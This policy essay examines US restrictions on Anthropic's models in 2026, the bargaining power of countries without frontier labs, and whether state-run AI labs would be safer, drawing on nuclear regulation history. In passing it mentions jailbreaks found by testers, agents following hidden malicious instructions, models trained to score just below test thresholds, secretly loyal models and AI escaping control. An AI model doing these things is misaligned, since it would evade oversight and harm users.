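This excuses the use of an emergency order, but not the secrecy. Commerce could have explained without a new law what threat it saw, what Anthropic had to fix and whether other models had the same weakness. Just Security urged it to publish all three. The White House also chose not to publish its August framework. There is a reasonable case for hiding the test itself, since a lab could train a model to score just below the threshold, but that is not a reason to hide who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company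 can appeal. Yicai reports that no single official is in charge, and that the national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries share the work.

Anthropic wants binding rules. Days before the order, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. This support is partly self-interested, because a leading lab can comply with such a system more easily than a small rival can. *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether the government should intervene at all, partly because of this advantage, but argues that any review should be predictable and fairly permissive.

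Congress had not passed such a system by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has bipartisan support in the House, but it and the Banks–Gillibrand proposal are still bills. In June, legislators circulated a draft federal framework that would temporarily suspend some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's already requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state stop a release.

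The labs disagree about what Congress should do. OpenAI wants one national standard to replace the state laws. Anthropic wants mandatory testing, and would accept replacing the state laws only with a federal law at least as strong. Google has proposed an industry-funded body, under federal supervision, to check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on open-weight models. While they disagree, the administration can keep making requests that labs are free to refuse, and can point to the Fable order as an example of what might follow a refusal.

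## What leverage does a country without a frontier lab have?

When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, the company and American officials negotiated a deal in 18 days. Allied governments had no part in it. Anthropic wanted to keep serving their citizens but legally could not, and the Commerce Department, which could allow it, lost little by making allies wait.

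### What the allies lost

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable to everyone, including Americans. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers losing a tool they had built into their work, though Fable had been out for only three days, so few of them had probably come to depend on it heavily. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and the US order ended that within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

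Allies fell behind American users on June 26, when the US Commerce Department let more than 100 American organizations resume using Mythos 5 but kept foreigners out. The order ended four days later, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office lobbied the White House to exempt Britain from the US curbs on access to Anthropic's AI, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) states that Britain asked and Washington refused, without naming a source. The reports of a refusal therefore rely on unnamed sources, but later events are consistent with them. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, administration officials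 had indicated that any reversal would probably apply to every country, and the eventual reversal did.

### Statements and money

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the episode showed why the country needed its own AI capability. President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the cutoff but said "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). TNW's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported that Carney, a former central banker, compared the danger to the "model risk" behind the 2008 crisis.

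The European Commission said that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for tech sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). The Dutch reaction in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* came from Bart Groothuis, a member of the European Parliament, not from the Dutch government. He said Europe needed its own models or would face "digital colonization".

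New public money has been much smaller, and governments had committed much of it before the cutoff. Canada published its AI strategy on June 4, eight days before the order. Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* lists the strategy's main sums, and the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* gives the budget for public computing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives Britain's additions.

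| Measure | Amount | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | Before the cutoff | Committed |
| Canadian public AI computing | C$925.6 million over five years | Before | Proposed in the 2025 budget, with C$800 million of it already set aside |
| Canada's Compute Access Fund | C$700 million more | Before | Committed |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million more | October 2026 | Announced |
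| Britain's AI Security Institute | £120 million more | October 2026 | Announced |
| Europe's new research lab, EFAI | More than €1 billion | December 2026 | Promised by its founders |
| British sovereign AI infrastructure | More than £20 billion | September 2026 | A request from technology executives |
| EU budget for 2028–2034 | A dedicated share for AI | November 2026 | A request from researchers and executives |

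Britain's extra £60 million for its fund would pay for less than a day of Anthropic's computing. *Resilience or reliance* (Koopman, 2026) reported that British executives want £20 billion, which would cover about eight months.

Some buyers have also changed suppliers. France cited the cutoff when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic firm, according to Tom's Hardware.

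### Access to a large market

The European Union has the strongest legal tool of any government without a leading lab. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them, publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

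These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, though models on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, take the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 rate for a year, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. A fine imposed now would be smaller because it would be based on the previous year's revenue.

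The EU's enforcement powers were only four months old in early December 2026, and its cases against large technology companies often take years, so the available evidence is mostly about what labs did in anticipation of enforcement. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. It asks them to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. The labs that signed in full had already published safety policies, so the code probably changed their practices less than it changed who could hold them to those policies.

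An earlier Italian case had a clearer effect. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. One national regulator had changed a lab's behavior, though the changes concerned privacy and were easy to make.

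A lab can also respond by staying out of the market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its models that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. European law sets conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it cannot force a company to sell one there. That limit mattered in June, when Anthropic was willing to sell but the US government would not let it. A European fine would have hurt Anthropic but not the Commerce Department.

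Washington can also put pressure on regulators. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" in its technology talks with the United States, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In the same briefing, he said the Commission looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. Britain has been more accommodating. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms (PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026)). In December his business secretary rejected mandatory independent testing, partly for fear of losing access to foreign models.

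### Chip machines, power and people

Some middle powers make things that every lab needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors for these machines, and South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that sits beside AI chips. If these suppliers stopped selling, the labs would eventually run short of computing power.

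Carrying out that threat would be slow and expensive. A chip factory can keep using the machines it has, so a ban on new ones would take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips. Refusing to service the old machines would work faster, but it would also cut off chips that European and Korean companies need. The United States could retaliate, since an ASML subsidiary in California makes the light sources for the machines.

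The Netherlands has so far used this power mainly at Washington's request. It has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China. No allied government is known to have threatened to withhold supplies over access to AI models. In late June 2026, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, without first getting the White House to lift its restrictions on their access to Anthropic's models.

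Countries can also offer land, electricity and money for data centers. OpenAI has partnered on large sites in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. The June 12 order made no exception for citizens of either country. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

Europe has less to offer as a host of AI infrastructure than its wealth suggests. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic institute ifo, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5 percent, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

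Talent is harder to use as leverage. Many leading researchers come from abroad, and the June order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. But a government cannot order researchers to come home, and it would need chips and a serious project to attract them. Google DeepMind, which helps build Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Britain has some legal power over it as an employer and a British company, but DeepMind's American owner decides what happens to its models.

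### A national testing institute

Britain's AI Security Institute gives the country a role at the frontier for a small fraction of what a lab would cost. In April 2026 it tested an early version of Mythos, which became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Labs also value the institute's reputation. Anthropic cited British as well as American testers when it defended Fable against the June order.

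Government testing has led at least one lab to change some of its safeguards. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had restructured its defenses after British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak. No other government without a frontier lab can easily point to as direct an influence on a model's safety as Britain had here. But Anthropic chose to let the testers in and to act on what they found.

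In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly did not let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, though it gave access to comparable American organizations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, says this was the first Anthropic release the institute had missed. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American labs. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Anthropic had not explained its decision.

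TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collected reactions to the decision. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a worrying precedent. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said it was unserious to base Britain's AI strategy on the institute for more than another two years. He expects Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset, which would make foreign testing look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, instead called for mandatory testing.

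TNW suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether this was an exception. The institute did test an early version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. This test counts against McBride's forecast for now, but it also confirms his point about who decides, because the institute gained nothing enforceable between September and November.

### Acting together

Several governments acting together could offer a lab or Washington more than any one of them could alone. At the G7 summit in Évian in June, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the strongest models. The partners could have been countries or companies, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss 'Trusted Partners' Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the main American in the talks. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI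 Models* (2026) reported that Macron also raised European access with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Such a scheme would help its members but would not give them a say over how labs build models. Chatham House warned that leaving other countries out would increase fears of a security gap between those with access and those without. India was not a G7 member but attended the summit, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for "broad and inclusive" access.

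On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron promoted. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

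The promised shared alerts could help a country with no lab, which might otherwise learn of a dangerous incident from the news. But the Call adds little to what OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised. It would have more effect if the countries that signed made the alerts a condition of selling in their markets.

Canada has been building ties with Europe since before the cutoff. In December 2025 it agreed with the EU to explore joint AI research, including the EU's planned frontier initiative, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their technological dependence. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists LawZero, the Canadian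 research organization founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a possible area for cooperation.

These agreements are mostly statements of intent. Carney and EU leaders announced two agreements, on security and conservation, when they met at the G7 days after the cutoff (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). RANE's *Canada Seeks to Deepen EU Ties to Offset Hostile U.S* (2026), written before Carney's planned September visit to Strasbourg, expected closer cooperation in technology and defense but not enough integration to displace the United States. Canada was not among the seven countries that launched Europe's new AI lab in December.

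### What a national model could do

A national model, or an open-weight model on national servers, could keep routine services running if Washington barred foreigners from every American model. The country would need enough machines as well as the weights. American companies run most of Europe's commercial cloud, so a government that kept its emergency model there would still depend on them. It would also have to decide in advance which services get priority, because its own chips could not support everything that citizens and companies do with American models.

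A national model would have much less influence on how Anthropic or OpenAI build theirs. Neither company has to change its safeguards just because Switzerland has trained a model with better data rules. A decent alternative could help indirectly by making a regulator's threat to suspend a lab's model more believable. It would help least in cybersecurity, where an older model is a poor substitute.

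The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a country looking for a fallback has a reason to use them. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout the June cutoff. The security executive Alex Stamos told The Verge that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models.

A government that runs a Chinese model on its own machines need not send data to China, but it still relies on training it could not observe. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time. The rate rose to 27 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. In either case, a ministry testing the model would have to guess which words make the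 flaws more frequent.

CAISI, the American government's testing body, found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI is an interested party because American companies compete with DeepSeek, but anyone with the weights can repeat the tests.

Beijing could also limit access to new versions by restricting model exports, as Washington did. A government could lower these risks by keeping Chinese models away from sensitive code and having a second model, even a weaker one, from a European or American developer.

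### Should middle powers build a lab together?

Carney has argued that middle powers must act together or have the great powers decide for them. Djuric (2026), in *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*, described his government's AI strategy as a bid to lead middle powers in building sovereign AI. On this view, a shared frontier lab would give its members secure access and a say in how at least one leading model is built. Its safety researchers could publish what they learned, and American labs would find it harder to tell regulators that they have no alternative.

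The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could more easily pay for a shared frontier lab than agree on how to run it. Together they produce more than $30 trillion a year, and matching Anthropic's research computing, at $20 billion to $26 billion a year, would cost less than 0.1 percent of that. But the cost grows every year, and the members would have to agree on who hosts the data center, who hires the chief scientist, who can use the weights and which requests the model should refuse. Airbus, a European partnership often cited as an example to follow, took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing. An aircraft design can sell for decades, which gave Airbus time that an AI lab would not have.

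A joint lab would also need American-designed chips. The US Commerce Department has much clearer legal authority over chip exports than over a chatbot's answers, so it could slow the lab down before the lab had a model to offer. The members could stockpile chips or develop their own, and Britain has begun investing in chip firms such as Fractile (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). Either would take years or add to the cost.

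Alternatively, each country could specialize in something that the labs or Washington value, such as chipmaking machines, testing or scientific data, and use it to bargain for access and safety terms. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't". Specializing costs less than building a frontier lab, and each specialty is useful even if the bargaining fails.

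Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows the appeal and the weakness of this approach. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Britain gets the best models for a task that matters to everyone, but Washington could withdraw the main tools of this national security laboratory, as it did in June.

Middle powers have so far specialized much more than they have bargained. They have rarely withheld anything a lab or Washington wanted, and Italy's brief action against ChatGPT is one of the few cases in which a government did and got a change in return. A joint lab would not solve this, because its members would still have to decide when to use their market power and control of chipmaking machines. Such a lab would make sense if they expected a long cutoff from all American models and could secure the chips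 first. For a short interruption like the one in June, tested open-weight models on domestic machines would cost far less and could be ready within months.

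## Would a model built by the state be safer?

Advocates of a public AI lab often expect it to be safer and more dependable than a private one. A state could remove some of the pressures that make companies hurry. But some government programs for dangerous technology, especially nuclear technology, have been much safer than others.

### What public ownership could remove

A company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was getting ahead. The paper examines how the US government might run the country's only project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every mental task, but takes no position on whether the government should.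 Such a project could set a single threshold at which training must stop, with no domestic competitor to carry on past it.

A state might also guard the weights better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study finding that, without official help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares company, national and allied projects and concludes that a national one may be the most secure because it can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and networks. It ranks an allied project second.

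In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a democratic case for public ownership. They want Congress to oversee the labs as public agencies that train only on properly licensed data and take no money from advertisers. A single public program could also replace the giant training runs that rival companies now duplicate. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let unhappy staff leave, but those leaving would include people who know how to test and secure the models.

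The democratic argument conflicts with the security argument, because Schneier and Sanders want open models while better security means keeping weights secret. The Swiss could publish everything about Apertus partly because it was far from the frontier. A government that owned a model as good as Mythos at finding security flaws would probably keep it closed, and the public would have to trust officials about how safe it was.

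### What could get worse

If the state built the model, officials would be judging the safety of their own project, and ministers who had promised success would be reluctant to hear bad news. Secrecy would also shut out people who now find problems. Researchers at Amazon discovered the way around Fable's filters by using the model, which they could not have done if it had been on a classified network.

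A state-built model would also mostly eliminate refusals like Anthropic's, which brought military surveillance and autonomous weapons before the courts and the press. A defense ministry that owned its model could remove limits on such uses with a memo. Its engineers could object or resign, but secrecy laws would restrict what they could tell anyone. The R Street Institute also warns that government control of communications technology has endangered free speech in the past.

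### Do public bodies follow safety rules?

Governments and companies own many of the same kinds of facility, so researchers can compare how well each obeys the law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) makes this comparison for two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act.

Public owners might be expected to comply with safety rules less well than private ones. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise the money. Fines also work less well on a public body, because they take money from the same public that the regulator is protecting. The threat of closure is weaker too, since the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy.

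For air pollution, Konisky and Teodoro studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For drinking water, they studied 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013. Each served at least 10,000 people, and about 89 percent were public. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for factors including the type of facility, its earlier violations, local income and poverty, the state and the year.

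| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
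| A fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

The absolute gaps are small. A public plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to break the air rules in a given year. When Konisky and Teodoro included every other kind of large air polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions.

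Most of these public owners were local bodies using mature technology, so the study is weak evidence about a national AI lab. But the reasons for the gap would probably apply more strongly to a national lab, because a president's flagship security project would have more powerful political backers than a town's waterworks. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of fights over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

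### One agency as promoter and regulator

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of protecting the public. The AEC was already building nuclear weapons, and it now also had to promote the new industry. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), written by the official historian of the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, calls these duties incompatible in many respects.

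In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) panel of outside safety experts reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Before the agency decided on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only in confidence. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before it ran the reactor. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, but nobody was hurt.

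Private companies were sometimes more cautious than the AEC. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor. Consolidated Edison said it would not load fuel at its plant near New York unless the insurance problem was solved, and General Electric threatened to stop work on another plant. Congress responded in 1957 by adding $500 million of government cover. The AEC was in a hurry largely because officials feared that the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race". A public AI lab could also rush even though it had no investors, and it would have no insurer to satisfy.

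Congress used the same 1957 law to make the safety panel permanent and to require public hearings and publication of the panel's reports on license applications. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

The AEC still tried to hide bad news. In late 1970 and early 1971, its researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long, and about 90 percent of the cooling water escaped through the same break that had drained the core. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the result was not conclusive. But the agency tried to keep the result from the public and even from its oversight committee, partly because it was seeking White House support for breeder reactors. It had already moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to breeders.

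James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1971, told the industry that the agency should act as "a referee serving the public interest". *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) recommends the same role for governments in AI. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation. On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC. The NRC and a separate energy research agency started on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

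The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not have to promote nuclear power, but it still missed warnings. In 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had gathered the reports and passed on the lesson. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study operating data and put at least two inspectors at every plant.

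### What the weapons plants left behind

The government owned the nuclear weapons plants, and contractors ran them. The agency that needed the plants' plutonium, rather than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, enforced most of their safety rules. The plants left contaminated soil and groundwater and millions of gallons of radioactive liquid waste, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Much of the liquid is in underground tanks at Hanford in Washington State, and some of the tanks have leaked.

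The Energy Department put its environmental liabilities at $544 billion in fiscal 2024, Nuclear Engineering International reported. More than $417 billion of that was for the office that cleans up after weapons production and government nuclear research. The Government Accountability Office estimates that the department could save up to $210 billion at Hanford alone by mixing some of the less radioactive waste into grout, a kind of cement.

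Outsiders had trouble enforcing the law at these plants. The Energy Department argued that the hazardous-waste law did not cover its weapons work until a federal court ruled against it in 1984. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that states could not fine federal facilities for past violations of the hazardous-waste and clean-water laws. Congress changed the hazardous-waste law later that year to allow such fines.

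The weapons plants are not proof that public ownership caused the pollution, because private industry also polluted heavily in those decades and no private company made plutonium for itself, which would have allowed a direct comparison. They are better evidence of what happens when an agency under pressure to produce works in secret and checks itself.

### Why the Navy's reactors did better

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program also worked in secret and largely regulated itself, but it has an excellent safety record. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from the late 1940s until 1982. Since its first submarine, Nautilus, sailed under nuclear power in 1955, the Navy has run its reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years and reports no reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, Thresher and Scorpion, and attributed neither loss to a reactor accident, although a reactor shutdown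 may have kept Thresher from surfacing.

Rickover's office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it could not pass problems on. He interviewed officer candidates himself. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported to him instead of to local managers, and examiners went aboard ships to test the crews. Directors now serve eight years, long enough to live with their own decisions. Crews also sleep close to the reactor, which gives them a strong reason to report faults.

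The Navy was willing to give up an advanced reactor design. It tried a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine, Seawolf, then replaced it with the water-cooled type it has used ever since. It also sent its designs to the civilian regulators' experts for review, though it did not need a license from them.

Self-regulation had weaknesses even here. In 2014 the Navy said it was expelling at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification tests at a training reactor. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years before anyone reported it.

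An AI lab could copy the Navy's long terms in office and resident inspectors, but the rest of the Navy's approach would be harder to copy. Engineers know what a safe reactor should do and can measure whether it does, but nobody has an equally good test for a frontier model. The Navy also improved one basic design over decades, while labs replace their models within months. A submarine's crew faces the danger first, whereas a model's mistakes may mostly hurt people outside the lab.

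### One project or several?

If the United States and its allies merged their labs into one AGI project, American companies would stop racing each other. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this might help less than it seems. Regulation could also slow the companies down, and companies sometimes compete to be safer, for instance by exposing flaws in each other's models.

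Pooling American chips in a single project might lengthen the country's lead over China and leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause. A single project could also afford better security, but it would attract more determined spies.

Forethought worries most that merging AI projects into one would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose misconduct, and the government would be less independent of the lab. Someone might train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, which would make a coup easier. Congress could write checks and balances into the project, but a later government could remove them more easily than it could get rid of rival companies. Forethought's best guess is that merging would probably do more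 harm than good, though it is very uncertain.

One reply to Forethought's argument is that every extra project is another chance for someone to build an AI that escapes control. Another is that a single bureaucratic project would greatly slow progress, which people who fear the technology would welcome. Both replies are strongest if the main danger is the AI itself, while Forethought's argument is strongest if the main danger is the people who control it.

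Private labs concentrate power as well. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies, who can release a model that others may misuse, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She cites polling that shows most Americans are uncomfortable with this authority. A state project would move the decision to release a model from several executives to one government, which also controls the army and the police.

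Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards against this danger. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority. Before each major stage, such as the start of pretraining or the first use of a model inside the project, staff would have to present evidence that the stage was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run. The president could also stop a run, but the board would decide whether to resume a run that staff had halted for safety reasons. She also borrows an NRC process in which experts outside an objector's chain of command review the complaint, and a stand-in can represent an objector who wants to remain anonymous.

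These are better safeguards than the AEC had, but Forethought's objection still applies, because it's unclear what would make the project obey its board once it controlled something so powerful.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond people at nearly all mental tasks, is a mistake if the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts that assumption, which is also the basis of the usual argument for a national crash program.

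If the assumption is right and the system could defeat any army, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the work was finished. The United States would lose its lead if spies stole the model, but keeping the model secure would give China more reason to attack. A race would also leave little time to learn how to control the system, and losing control of it would be a catastrophe. Even a controlled system would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country.

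Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. The table uses invented payoffs to show what one country gets in their example.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. With these payoffs, holding back is better when 10p > p + 1, which means p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

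The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning the race alone. If a government thought winning was worth 9, it would gain by holding back only if it were more than 50 percent sure that the other side would too. At 10 or more, it would never gain by holding back. So Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on whether governments believe that victory would be nearly as dangerous as defeat.

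Others have reached similar conclusions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

The argument is weakest on verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so countries could check that nobody was cheating. That looks doubtful now that the same models write office software and find flaws in power-grid systems. Outsiders have also overestimated how much computing power Anthropic's models took, which suggests they cannot easily tell from a data center what a lab is training.

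The trap also applies to private labs, since a rival that feared superintelligence would have much the same reason to attack one that worked closely with the Pentagon. A national project would probably make the fear worse by showing that the state wanted the technology for itself. A modest public model such as Apertus would not cause this fear.

An international project might reduce the fear by including the countries that would otherwise race. One note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) tentatively finds such a project feasible and desirable. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress and does not plan to pursue it further.

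### Which safeguards need a public owner?

The nuclear cases give the strongest support to independent inspection. The weapons plants faced real enforcement only after courts and Congress gave outsiders power over them. The NRC put resident inspectors in private power plants, and Rickover had his own people in the shipyards. The same kind of inspection could work at private AI labs.

Publishing test results also works whether a state or a company owns the model. The 1957 law made the safety panel's reports public, so the AEC could no longer approve a reactor while hiding its experts' doubts. A state lab doing military work would have more excuses to classify its results, though it could let cleared outsiders see them.

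Separating the builder from the regulator is easier when the builder is a private company. A state lab would need a regulator that answered to someone else and could stop a training run. Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that such a regulator might be reluctant to use that power on another part of the government. The Navy's experience shows that a program can sometimes manage without this separation, but the Navy had long-serving technical leaders and a technology that changed slowly.

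Governments could improve security at AI labs without owning them. Private defense contractors already protect secrets under government rules, and officials could set similar rules for model weights and help labs meet them.

The safety benefit that depends most on state ownership is the ability to pause development. A law could order all domestic labs to pause at once, so that none lost customers to another, but they would still have to pay for the computing they had ordered. A state-owned lab could pause for a year without going bankrupt, if its leaders were willing.

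A government that decides to build its own model anyway should set up the regulator first. After the dispute over the Michigan reactor, congressional staff advised against creating a separate nuclear regulator, mainly because they thought it would be too hard to recruit qualified people. Congress did not create one for another 17 years.
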